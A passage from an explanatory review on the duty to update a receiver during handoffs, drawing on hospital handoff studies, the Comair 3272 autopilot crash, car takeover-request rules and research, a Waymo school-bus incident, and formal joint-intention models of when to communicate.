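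Residents also reported 47% fewer cases of patients harmed by a poor handoff. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year, and reports of minor harm fell from 17.5 to 9.3. These reports are weaker evidence than the record reviews in the earlier study, because the residents knew that their hospital was trying to improve handoffs and may have judged them more favourably afterwards. The project again had no randomised comparison group, and the organisers chose the hospitals from 80 applicants partly for their institutional support. Several of the researchers held shares in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and independent statisticians analysed the data.

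A randomised trial in Argentina was less encouraging. Researchers introduced a Spanish version of I-PASS in six children's intensive care units, in random order, and reviewed 1,465 patient records. Staff followed the handoff format much more closely, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 patient days both before and after the change. The data are consistent with anything from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, so I-PASS may have had a moderate benefit that the trial was too small to detect. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a more complete briefing always makes patients safer.

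The orthopaedic study *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* also found better handoffs without a notable change in clinical outcomes, though it too may have been too small to detect one. Staff used the contingency section less over time. The researchers thought staff might not have understood the term, or might have seen little need for the section because most patients recovering from orthopaedic surgery are stable. Staff labelled only 1.6% of patients as watchers, which the researchers considered too low. A doctor who expects no change has little reason to write an if-then plan, so patients who deteriorate unexpectedly may not have one.

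### Handoffs between distant hospitals

The I-PASS studies tested handoffs between people in the same building. Helmig, Cox and colleagues (2020), in *Handoff Communication between Remote Healthcare Facilities*, adapted the method for children with cancer who travelled between St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis and two affiliated clinics in other cities. The three sites shared responsibility for these children but had no consistent way of telling each other about changes. In one case, St. Jude did not tell a clinic that a child was coming back for chemotherapy, and the treatment started late.

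The sites used different electronic record systems. The clinics could look up a child's record at St. Jude, but St. Jude's staff could not see the clinics' records. Doctors at St. Jude therefore depended on the clinics to report any change to a child's treatment.

The team created an email template called SMART, which covers a plan summary, medications, actions, the return visit and confirmation of the transfer. The clinician who last saw the child sent the email to the whole receiving team, because earlier messages had sometimes gone to one person who was out of the office. Someone on that team then had to reply. Writing or reading the email took five to ten minutes.

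Staff completed the exchange for six of eight transfers in the first three months and for all four in the next four months. The team counted an exchange as complete only if the receiver confirmed getting the email. They reported no harm linked to the template, but 12 transfers are far too few to show that it made care safer, and the team had no earlier figures for comparison. Staff ratings of communication did not change significantly, although some written comments were enthusiastic.

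The SMART template is a good example of a confirmed briefing, but it does not deal with a patient who gets worse after the email is sent. It was meant to be sent within the 48 hours before the child arrived, so the information could be almost two days old on arrival. Helmig and colleagues say that email is unsuitable for emergencies and urgent problems may need a telephone call. The template was also meant to make receivers confirm that they understood the plan, but the team measured only whether they confirmed receipt.

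Only a few of the centres that Herrigel and colleagues surveyed wanted updates every two to four hours on patients waiting for a bed. In *Interhospital transfers pose plenty of problems* (Today's Hospitalist, 2016), Herrigel describes centres with good communication that combined these updates with an alert to the accepting doctor whenever the patient's condition changed.

Herrigel also wants senders to report trends. If a patient now on a ventilator needed only two litres of oxygen that morning, the receiver should hear about it quickly, because the patient's present condition does not show how fast it is changing. Bedside nurses are often the first to notice a change, but 77% of the centres did not require them to join the call between the two doctors and the transfer centre.

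A receiving hospital that demands frequent updates can also lose patients to one that does not. Herrigel says that referring hospitals too often choose a centre that asks for little paperwork or "accepts everybody". If that is common, hospitals have a reason to keep their requirements light, and a shared regional standard would work better than each hospital setting its own.

The survey recorded what centres required, but did not test whether patients did better with updates every two hours than every 24. Yu and colleagues interviewed nurses at receiving hospitals for the research behind *Better care coordination needed for interhospital transfers*, and the nurses' accounts suggest that practice often falls short. They described changes in care that nobody had added to the documents, and sometimes they got a report only a minute or two after the patient arrived.

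### From sending a result to acting on it

In *Clinical laboratory diagnostic stewardship as boundary infrastructure*, Yao, Deng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 46 people at two large hospitals in Shaoyang, China, about how laboratory requests and results lead to action. They warn that a system for reporting critical results may record that a result was sent or acknowledged without establishing that anyone with the authority to act understood the result and acted on it.

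If a laboratory finds a dangerously high potassium level, four separate things have to happen, and a record that one happened does not prove that the next did.

| Step | Example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | The laboratory's computer sends the result at 14:00 | The message may go to a ward that the patient has left |
| Receipt | The result appears on a screen at the nurses' station | Nobody may have read it |
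| Acknowledgement | A nurse clicks to confirm it at 14:05 | The nurse may be unable to prescribe treatment, or to find a doctor who can |
| Action | A doctor examines the patient and starts treatment at 14:40 | The treatment may not work, but someone has taken charge |

Interviewees said that the first hospital, which had more formal procedures and an accredited laboratory, kept records that staff could trace, but they complained of too many alerts, generic comments on reports, and cases that looked finished because someone had completed the procedure. The second hospital relied more on staff knowing whom to call. Staff there could get advice that fitted the patient, but they had more trouble finding help after hours and checking later what had happened.

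Yao and colleagues conclude that formal systems and personal contact complement each other. For an urgent update, a hospital could have the sender phone the person in a role that is always staffed, such as the doctor on duty, and record who agreed to act. The study collected accounts from two hospitals and did not measure outcomes, so it cannot show how often an acknowledged result goes without treatment or whether these steps would make that less common.

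After a patient is transferred to another hospital, a nurse at the sending hospital may acknowledge a late test result and clear the alert. The computer then shows that someone has dealt with the result, even though the doctor now treating the patient doesn't know about it. The alert should therefore stay open until someone at the receiving hospital accepts the result.

### What surveys can add

Surveys can cover many more workplaces than interviews, but in less detail. In the 885 hospitals that Lee and colleagues studied, staff who reported good teamwork between units also tended to say that fewer things "fall between the cracks" when patients moved between them. The same pattern would fit updates, since a nurse is probably more willing to ring a ward where she expects a helpful answer.

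However, the survey had no questions about updates, and fewer than 4% of respondents identified themselves as physicians. The 2010 data came from hospitals that had volunteered. A more recent study, *When teamwork is not enough*, also measured handoffs through staff's answers to a standard safety questionnaire. Such answers cannot show whether a particular receiver learned of a particular change in time.

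### No trial of updates alone

No published trial appears to have isolated the effect of updates sent after the first briefing. The randomised trials tested the briefing itself. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) tested a package that included training, standard procedures, and a fixed time and place for doctors to meet. Most of the evidence on structured briefings comes from handoffs within a single unit. The review *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* notes that direct evidence is more limited for patients who move from the emergency department to a ward.

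The trials therefore support structured briefing, with mixed results for patient harm, but they do not support the duty to update. The case for that duty rests on accidents, what experienced workers do, and the fact that a receiver cannot prepare for a change without knowing about it. AMC PSO's 2021 advice to update the receiver after a long delay likewise came from agreement among experts.

A direct test would have to hold the briefing constant. Every hospital in the trial could use the same structured first call, and researchers could randomly choose which ones must also call back when a patient crosses a set threshold, such as needing twice as much oxygen. They could then compare how often patients arrived to find the wrong kind of bed or no suitable specialist. The trial would need many transfers, because the extra call could help only the patients who got worse while they waited.

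## Studies of automation that hands control to a person

An autopilot hands an aircraft back to the pilots whenever it disconnects. When the pilots switch it off themselves, they are usually ready to fly. But an autopilot can also disconnect automatically when the aircraft passes a limit, and by then the aircraft is often already difficult to control. Before disconnecting, the autopilot may have been correcting a growing problem so smoothly that the pilots did not notice it.

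In this kind of handoff the machine is the sender, and nobody gives a briefing. Any warning depends on a sensor and a threshold that an engineer chose years earlier. The people who design and certify the aircraft therefore have to fulfill the duty to update before any handoff occurs.

### Comair flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, a Comair Embraer EMB-120, a twin-engine turboprop, crashed while approaching Detroit from the Cincinnati area, killing all 29 people aboard. The NTSB's accident report, which the FAA publishes online, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders.

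A thin layer of rough ice probably formed on the front edges of the aircraft's wings as it descended through cloud from 7,000 to 4,000 feet. In wind tunnel tests that recreated the conditions, the ice was no more than a quarter of an inch thick and hard to see, but it greatly reduced lift and increased drag. The aircraft's performance began to decline about five minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The autopilot was flying a series of descents, turns and speed changes, so the pilots may not have noticed the decline. They did not mention ice in the last five minutes of the cockpit recording.

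A controller told the crew to slow to 150 knots and then to turn left. The final sequence took about 20 seconds.

| Time | Aircraft and autopilot | What the pilots could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 15:54:05 | The autopilot begins the left turn | A normal turn |
| 15:54:08 | The aircraft reaches 4,000 feet and the autopilot starts holding that altitude | Falling airspeed |
| 15:54:10 | The bank passes 20 degrees and the autopilot turns the control wheel right to counter it | The wheel moving against the turn |
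| 15:54:20.8 | The speed is down to 147 knots and the bank is still steepening | The captain points out the low-speed indicator |
| 15:54:24.1 | The bank passes 45 degrees and the autopilot disconnects | The autopilot alarm, and a stall warning at about the same time |
| 15:54:25.9 | The bank reaches about 140 degrees, with the nose 17 degrees down | The aircraft almost upside down |

The autopilot had been countering a roll to the left for 14 seconds. It was holding the control wheel about 18 degrees to the right just before it disconnected. Without that correction, the wheel swung to about 19 degrees left in less than two seconds. The pilots lost the autopilot's help just as they got their first clear warning. They moved the controls within a second but could not recover.

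The pilots might have noticed the wheel turning right while the aircraft banked left. But until about eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected, the wheel had moved no more than 10 degrees and the bank was no steeper than 30 degrees, only slightly more than in a normal turn. The pilots were also adding power to stop the speed from falling. Simulator tests after the accident indicated that, almost until the disconnection, they could have kept control by reducing the angle at which the wings met the air.

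NTSB's *Comair Findings* lists two changes that might have helped. If the pilots had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the growing force needed to hold the turn. An alarm could also have sounded when the bank first exceeded the autopilot's normal limit of about 25 degrees. Based on the recorded timings, that alarm would have come between 8 and 14 seconds before the autopilot disconnected.

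The crew of another EMB-120, Westair flight 7233, had a better outcome. They felt the aircraft shudder and switched off the autopilot themselves before the aircraft reached an unusual attitude. It rolled from side to side and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they regained control. They had also switched on their deicing equipment, so taking over earlier was not the only difference.

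The NTSB blamed the Comair crash mainly on the FAA's standards for flight in ice, the FAA's failure to make airlines adopt an approved deicing procedure, and the lack of adequate minimum speeds, rather than on the missing warning. It also criticised the crew for accepting 150 knots without extending the flaps, which would have given them a larger margin above a stall.

### The revision that did not reach the pilots

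A second update, this one between people, had failed months earlier. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* describes six incidents between 1989 and 1995 in which ice slowed the same type of aircraft and caused it to roll. In April 1996 Embraer revised its manual to advise inflating the deicing boots, rubber strips that crack ice off the wings, at the first sign of ice. The manual had previously advised waiting until the ice was a quarter to half an inch thick.

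Comair received the revision but did not adopt it, so its pilots were still using a procedure that the manufacturer had replaced nine months earlier. The airline feared that inflating the boots too early would push the ice outward into a hollow shell that the boots could not break. Tests after the accident found no sign of this on the EMB-120. The FAA inspector responsible for Comair lacked the information to judge whether the airline should have adopted the change.

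The same kind of upset happened again in March 2001, according to AINonline's *icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009). The autopilot of another Comair EMB-120, cruising at 17,000 feet, kept raising the nose as the speed fell and then suddenly disconnected. The aircraft dropped to 10,000 feet before the pilots regained control.

### Warnings before an autopilot disconnects

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) set new standards for autopilots and related systems, covering new designs and significant changes to existing ones. An older aircraft may therefore lack the warnings that a new design would have. The current regulation requires a light and a sound for each pilot after the autopilot disconnects (FAA). The Comair crew had an alarm when their autopilot disconnected, but it came too late.

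The detailed advice on earlier warnings is in the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which describes one acceptable way of meeting the regulation. The FAA calls the principle "bark before bite". If disconnecting the autopilot could leave the pilots with an aircraft that takes exceptional skill or alertness to fly, they should get an alert first. The FAA asks designers to consider three situations:

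- The autopilot is holding a sustained correction to one side, for example because one wing has more ice or one engine has failed.
- It is holding a sustained correction to keep the nose up or down.
- The aircraft has passed the bank or pitch limits that the autopilot normally observes.

The first and third both applied to the Comair flight. The alert should give the pilots enough time to recognise the problem, put their hands on the controls and disconnect the autopilot themselves. The FAA also prefers the autopilot to stay engaged while it is holding a large correction, because an automatic disconnection would suddenly remove that correction.

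The FAA takes a similar approach to low speed. A designer can have the system correct the speed, disconnect, or continue as before, but in all three cases the system should alert the crew first. The alert should include both a sound and a visual signal. The FAA also wants the crew to be told when ice begins to affect the autopilot's performance.

In 1998 the NTSB recommended that turboprop pilots fly by hand whenever they switch on anti-ice equipment, so they could feel changes in how the aircraft handled. But flying by hand adds work during an already busy approach, and a later NTSB recommendation, quoted by AINonline, made an exception for short periods of high workload. The FAA's 2014 guidance does not require pilots to disconnect the autopilot in every such case, because the autopilot can help them in difficult conditions. Under the same guidance, designers should make sure the autopilot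 does not hide a hazard.

### The takeover request in a car

In a conditionally automated car, the driver can look away from the road while the system drives, but must take over when asked. The car therefore has to keep driving safely while the driver puts down a phone, looks up and works out what is happening.

UN Regulation 157, first adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised this to 130 km/h. The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out what must happen:

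1. The system detects that it is approaching a limit, such as the end of the motorway, or that something has failed. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop the car safely before reaching it if the driver does not respond.
2. It shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel and gives a further signal, such as a sound. It may add an explanation, but does not have to.
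3. It keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down, but normally should not stop in the lane during this phase.
4. Within four seconds, it must make the request more insistent and add a vibration or another signal the driver can feel, unless the car is already stationary.
5. If the driver has not taken over, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop. After a severe failure it may begin at once.

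The driver can take over at any point, including while the car is stopping. During a takeover request, the system can switch itself off once it detects that the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention to the road. This is a stricter test than having the driver press a button to acknowledge the request, but the driver may still not have seen the hazard. The request may not include the reason for the takeover, so the driver has to look at the road to find it.

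Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how the car drives while an authorised system is driving. This protection continues for a set period after the system asks the person to take over, and the car must be able to cope safely if the person does not respond in time. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

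In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the new Regulation 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, and that the final version changed the draft's requirements for what a vehicle does when it needs a fallback.

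The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also wants countries to define the role of a "fallback user" in the same way. Otherwise, the same alarm could make a driver responsible sooner in one country than in another.

### How long drivers need

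Drivers can put their hands on the wheel quickly but take longer to drive well. In *Take over!*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. A short reaction time can therefore mean that the driver acted before fully understanding the situation.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-urgent requests for drivers to take back control. They had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with and without something to read. The drivers took from about two to 26 seconds to resume control, with a median of about four and a half seconds without the reading task and about six with it. In the earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, drivers had on average about six seconds' warning and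 reacted in about three.

Regulation 157 normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop, and the slowest of these drivers would still have been preparing at that point. However, they had no deadline in the experiment, and some would probably have moved faster if the car had started to brake. The spread of times matters more to a designer than the median, because the fallback exists for the slowest drivers.

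Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured steering after drivers took over in a simulator. The drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to reach steady control of the car's position in the lane. A driver can become responsible for the car when she grips the wheel, but she may drive less steadily than usual for the next half-minute.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies. Drivers took over more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at another task. They took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had been through a takeover earlier in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration instead of being only visual.

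This research supports asking the person early to take over, and alerting them through more than one sense. But a sensor failure or a sudden obstacle may leave no time to ask early, in which case the system has to brake or steer itself.

### Showing that the system is becoming less certain

A takeover request is a single message sent when the system reaches a threshold. The system could instead show throughout the journey how well it is performing, so that the person can prepare to take over as conditions worsen.

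In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this idea with thirty flight instructors in simulated icing. The instructors used a computer aid that helped them detect and respond to ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to change their response when the first one did not work.

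In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs* (2013), Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers use a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of the uncertainty in the car's ability to drive, and the other did not. The drivers with the display took over faster when needed, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the system less, which was reasonable given the snow.

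Simpler displays have helped too. Beller and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed 28 simulator drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation then failed, drivers who had seen the symbol kept a larger safety margin, measured by the time left before a collision.

Seppelt and Lee (2007), in *Making adaptive cruise control limits visible*, showed drivers how their car was closing on the vehicle in front and how this related to the cruise control's limits. Drivers with the display braked faster and more consistently when the system could not slow the car enough, and none of them crashed then. The paper suggested continuous information as an alternative to last-moment crash warnings. However, the experiment compared the display with no display, so it does not show that continuous information works better than a well-timed alarm.

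Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, showed drivers a continuous display of the system's uncertainty, made up of a stylised heartbeat and a number. These drivers took over more safely, but they reported a higher workload and did worse at the visual search task they were doing meanwhile. Automated driving frees little of a driver's attention if she has to keep checking the display.

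Someone absorbed in another task may also miss a gradual change. The FAA warns in its autopilot guidance that showing a mode change on a display may not be enough to catch a busy crew's attention, and tells designers to consider an alert as well. A sensible design would therefore show the trend on a quiet display and add an alarm for when the person has to act.

The confidence figure also has to be right. The Comair aircraft's stall warning was set for clean wings. It normally activated when the wings met the air at 10 degrees, eight degrees below the angle at which a clean wing would stall. In wind tunnel tests, a wing with thin, rough ice and a small ridge could stall at five or six degrees. A display based on the clean-wing setting would have shown a comfortable margin until the aircraft was out of control.

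These experiments all date from before 2025, and they tested particular displays in particular simulated cars and aircraft. They are good evidence that people can use information about a system's limits, but they do not show how well a current driving system can estimate its own limits.

### Whether more updates would be ignored

More frequent updates may distract people or teach them to ignore the messages. Some of the clearest evidence comes from hospitals. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, filmed 36 nurses at work for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in the intensive care unit and 99% on the ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had been exposed to more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

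The study was observational, so busy periods might explain part of the delay, since a nurse with many alarms may also have many other things to do. But the delay matters to a patient who needs help, whether the nurse has stopped trusting the alarms or is busy with other work.

The findings from air traffic control are less worrying. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts at American control centres, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or answered them later. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they could see the traffic for themselves.

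That difference may explain much of the disagreement. A controller watching a radar screen can check an alert against the aircraft's paths, but a driver reading a book must look up first. The same rate of false alarms could therefore do more harm in a self-driving car. These controllers also handled high-altitude traffic, so the result does not show that the frequent alerts in the Washington tower were harmless.

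Aviation rules are meant to limit the number of urgent messages. Under *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, a warning is for a condition that needs an immediate response. A caution is for a condition that pilots must know about immediately but respond to later, and an advisory ranks below both. The system must remove an alert once the condition ends, so that pilots are not left with outdated information.

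American guidance compiled by the DOT (2013) requires designers to let the crew acknowledge and silence most attention-getting signals. This frees the pilots to deal with the problem, but they can also silence an alarm without fixing its cause. The FAA therefore tells autopilot designers to set thresholds that avoid nuisance alerts. A threshold that is too high delays the warning, so designers have to weigh the value of each message against the distraction it causes.

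An update can also arrive without demanding attention. If heavy rain gradually lowers an automated car's confidence, the car could change a light at the edge of the driver's view and save the alarm for a takeover request. But the person should not be able to miss an update about a blocker or dismiss it by accident.

### A robotaxi that asked for help

Some driverless taxis can ask a person in another city for advice while still driving themselves. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a case in Austin, Texas, where this went wrong.

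On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way stopped and sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

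The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean either that it was another vehicle or that the bus had finished loading. A question about the stop arms alone would have been easier to answer and check. As with the helicopter crew over the Potomac, a one-word answer did not show what the person was looking at.

The taxi never handed over control. It was a Level 4 vehicle, which must manage failures and stop safely without a human driver within a limited area or set of conditions. The agent could only give information or advice. Unlike the agent, the taxi was at the scene, and its sensors could keep following the bus after the taxi sent its question. The duty to watch for changes therefore belonged with the taxi and the company operating it.

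The agent was still responsible for giving a correct answer from the information available. The NTSB has not yet said what images the agent saw, how recent they were or how long the agent took to answer. The agent may have misread a clear picture or received a poor one, and these faults would need different fixes.

In either case, the extended stop arm was a reason for the taxi to stay stopped. Even after the agent answered, the taxi could have waited for its own evidence that the arms had folded. A mistaken "No" would then have delayed the taxi instead of releasing it. But a taxi with a dirty camera might block the road for a long time, so it would also need a way to reach someone who could inspect the scene or direct it somewhere safe.

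Human drivers made the same mistake that morning. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars. But Waymo had already told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software because of similar incidents. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Austin school officials counted at least 19 violations by Waymo vehicles, and that a Senate investigation raised concerns about how companies use remote staff. The NTSB has not determined the cause of the January incident.

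Remote staff also pass information to other people. A separate NTSB preliminary report describes a Waymo vehicle that hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries. An agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to move to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The agent was both the receiver of the vehicle's report and the sender of the call for help, so an error in the vehicle's report could also have reached the police.

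### What simulators leave out

Most of the takeover and display experiments used simulators, because it would be dangerous to let a real car fail while its driver wasn't paying attention. Simulators also let researchers give every driver the same obstacle at the same moment, but drivers may behave differently in them than on the road.

People in a driving experiment know that something is likely to happen. They may face several takeovers in an hour, while the owner of a reliable automated car might go for months without an urgent one. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over faster after an earlier takeover, which suggests that repeated trials make drivers look better prepared than they would be in ordinary driving. Simulator drivers cannot be hurt, which may make them less careful. These two effects work in opposite directions, so researchers cannot correct a simulator time by a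 fixed number of seconds.

Short experiments cannot show whether drivers keep looking at a confidence display after months of uneventful trips. In most experiments, researchers decide when the automation will fail, so they can make the display change beforehand. A real system may show high confidence right up to a failure, or low confidence on hundreds of trips that end safely. Either pattern could teach drivers to ignore the display.

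The effects of ice are also hard to reproduce in a flight simulator, because engineers must first know how an iced aircraft handles. After the Comair crash, the NTSB did not know how badly ice had affected the controls, so it could not determine whether the training both pilots had completed four months earlier in recovering from extreme attitudes could have saved the aircraft.

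## Formal models of when to report a change

Designers of autopilots and automated cars decide in advance which changes should set off a warning. Researchers in philosophy and artificial intelligence have looked for more general principles that explain why partners owe each other updates and when an update is worth the effort of sending.

### Joint intentions

In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) asked what distinguishes a team from individuals who merely act at the same time. Two drivers in a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they coordinate by following signs and rules.

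Suppose Bob does not know the way home from a party, and Alice agrees to drive ahead of him until he recognises the streets. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) first consider an arrangement in which each driver simply intends to do their part and knows that the other does too. This arrangement would allow Alice to speed away if she realised that she did not know where Bob lives.

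The convoy can fail even if Alice knows the way. When she turns into a side street, Bob may think that she is lost and look for his own route. When Bob stops with engine trouble, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive on. Each has to guess what the other's behaviour means, because neither has promised to explain it.

In a joint commitment, both parties keep a goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. Mutual belief means that each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. A party who privately reaches one of these conclusions can stop pursuing the goal, but must then work to make the conclusion mutually known.

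Suppose a small hospital and a specialist centre are jointly committed to moving a patient for surgery. The doctor at the small hospital might learn that a visiting surgeon has already operated, that the patient cannot survive the journey, or that a new scan shows no need for an operation. In each case she can stop arranging the transfer, but she must tell the surgeon at the centre.

If the sender cancels the transfer silently, she breaks her commitment, because the surgeon is relying on her to tell him. He keeps an operating room ready even after an hour without news, which is reasonable only if she will tell him when his effort is pointless. Levesque and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because the joint effort would collapse at the first doubt if each partner gave up as soon as they suspected that the other had.

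### The definition in symbols

Let x be the sender, y the receiver and p the shared goal. The definition uses these expressions:

- BEL(x, p) means that x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) means that x wants p.
- MB(x, y, p) means that x and y mutually believe p.
- ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time.
- □¬p means that p will never be true, so the goal is impossible.
- ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

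Levesque and colleagues define a "weak goal", which x has if any one of three conditions holds:

WG(x, y, p) = [¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)]
∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))]
∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))]

Agent x is still pursuing goal p, or believes that p is achieved and wants this to be mutually known, or believes that p is impossible and wants this to be mutually known.

Two parties have a joint commitment if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it. They must also mutually believe that each has at least a weak goal of p, and this has to remain so until one of three mutual beliefs arrives:

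MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q)

Here q is the reason for pursuing p, such as the patient's need for surgery, so p is irrelevant if q is false. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, restates the theory so that a party who privately discovers that q is false must also make this known.

Suppose x privately concludes that p is impossible. The joint commitment still requires x to have a weak goal, because the parties do not yet mutually believe that p is impossible. The first condition of the weak goal fails because a rational agent cannot pursue what it believes to be impossible, and the second fails because x does not believe that p is achieved. Only the third condition is left, so x must want the impossibility to become mutually known, which creates the duty to report. The proof assumes that x does not change its mind.

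### What the definition leaves out

Under this definition, the sender has no duty to report that a goal has only become harder to achieve. If the patient's chance of surviving surgery falls from 90% to 60%, the operation is still possible and still needed, so the doctor doesn't have to report the change. The two hospitals could require a report by choosing a narrower goal, such as delivering a patient who is fit for an ordinary ward. The doctor must then call once the patient needs intensive care, because that goal has become impossible.

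The definition also sets no deadline. The symbol ◇ means only that the parties must eventually reach mutual belief, so a doctor who calls after the surgeon has sent his team home still satisfies the definition.

Levesque and colleagues assume that the parties can always reach mutual belief, but this is very hard over an unreliable connection. If the doctor sends the surgeon a message, she needs an acknowledgement to know that it arrived. The surgeon cannot be sure that she received his acknowledgement unless she confirms it, and her confirmation could also get lost. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one cannot be sure that it arrived. In practice, people settle for one or two confirmations.

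The theory also does not account for the cost of a message. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out that the theory does not specify exactly when to communicate. In an early system by Jennings, agents reported that a goal was achieved as soon as they believed it was. Tambe's system has agents weigh the cost of a message before sending it.

### Joint activity

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, start from how people coordinate in conversations, relay races, traffic and football coaching. In their account, people are in a joint activity if they intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. They enter a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to support coordination, which requires anyone who means to drop out to tell the others.

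The compact also requires partners to correct each other's false beliefs when they notice them, which includes telling each other about changes the other could not see. It therefore applies when the patient's chances have fallen to 60% and the doctor knows that the surgeon still believes they are 90%. The doctor has to correct that belief even though the operation is still possible.

A companion article, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), applies the idea to machines. An automated partner should be able to signal that it cannot fully do its part, and should also signal when it is having trouble or nearing its limits. The Comair autopilot, which silently compensated for ice on a wing, is an example of automation that failed to do this. The article warns that alarms with fixed thresholds usually sound too early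 or too late, but offers no method for setting better thresholds.

Partners also have to limit how much coordination disrupts their work. Klein and colleagues mention aviation accidents in which pilots missed critical steps after controllers' requests interrupted their checklists. A sender therefore has to weigh the receiver's need for information against the harm an interruption might do.

Both works reason from examples and earlier research. They do not measure whether teams that follow the compact do better.

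### When a message is worth sending

Tambe developed a program called STEAM to control teams of simulated military helicopters and football players. In an earlier version of the helicopter simulation, the pilots followed coordination plans that programmers had written for particular situations. One commander finished fighting and flew home without the rest of the company. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle and told nobody, so the team planned an unnecessary detour around it.

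STEAM gave the pilots joint intentions, which required them to agree when a shared task began and ended. This would have produced a flood of messages, so Tambe added a rule for deciding which ones to send. The rule uses four quantities:

- B is the benefit to the team of ending the shared task.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the receiver does not already know the fact.
- C<sub>mt</sub> is the loss if the receiver acts in ignorance.
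- C<sub>c</sub> is the cost of the message.

If the sender communicates, the team can expect B − C<sub>c</sub>. If the sender stays silent, it can expect B − τC<sub>mt</sub>. The sender should therefore communicate when

τ × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub>

Suppose a patient at a small hospital is waiting for transfer to a larger one. A call about a change in his condition takes five minutes of the doctors' time, and there is a 90% chance that the larger hospital does not know about the change. If he is stable and only his temperature has risen slightly, not knowing might add two minutes of checking on arrival. The expected loss from not calling is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 minutes, which is less than the five minutes for a call, so the doctor need not call.

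If the patient's blood pressure is falling, the larger hospital might lose 120 minutes finding an intensive care bed after he arrives. The expected loss is now 0.9 × 120 = 108 minutes, so the doctor should call, even if the larger hospital can read his electronic record and has probably seen the change. With a loss this large, staying silent is better only if she is about 96% sure that the larger hospital knows.

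The rule includes losses to the whole team, so a tired doctor who counts only her own five minutes will call too rarely. The example also treats a minute of a doctor's time as equal to a minute's delay for a very sick patient, which understates the case for calling.

Revised flight estimates have a fixed trigger of three minutes, whereas STEAM's threshold depends on the situation. In clear weather, its pilots do not tell each other when they pass a point on the route, because their teammates can see this and missing it would do little harm. They do report enemy tanks, even though their teammates have probably seen them, because the loss would be great if they had not.

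### When the sender is unsure

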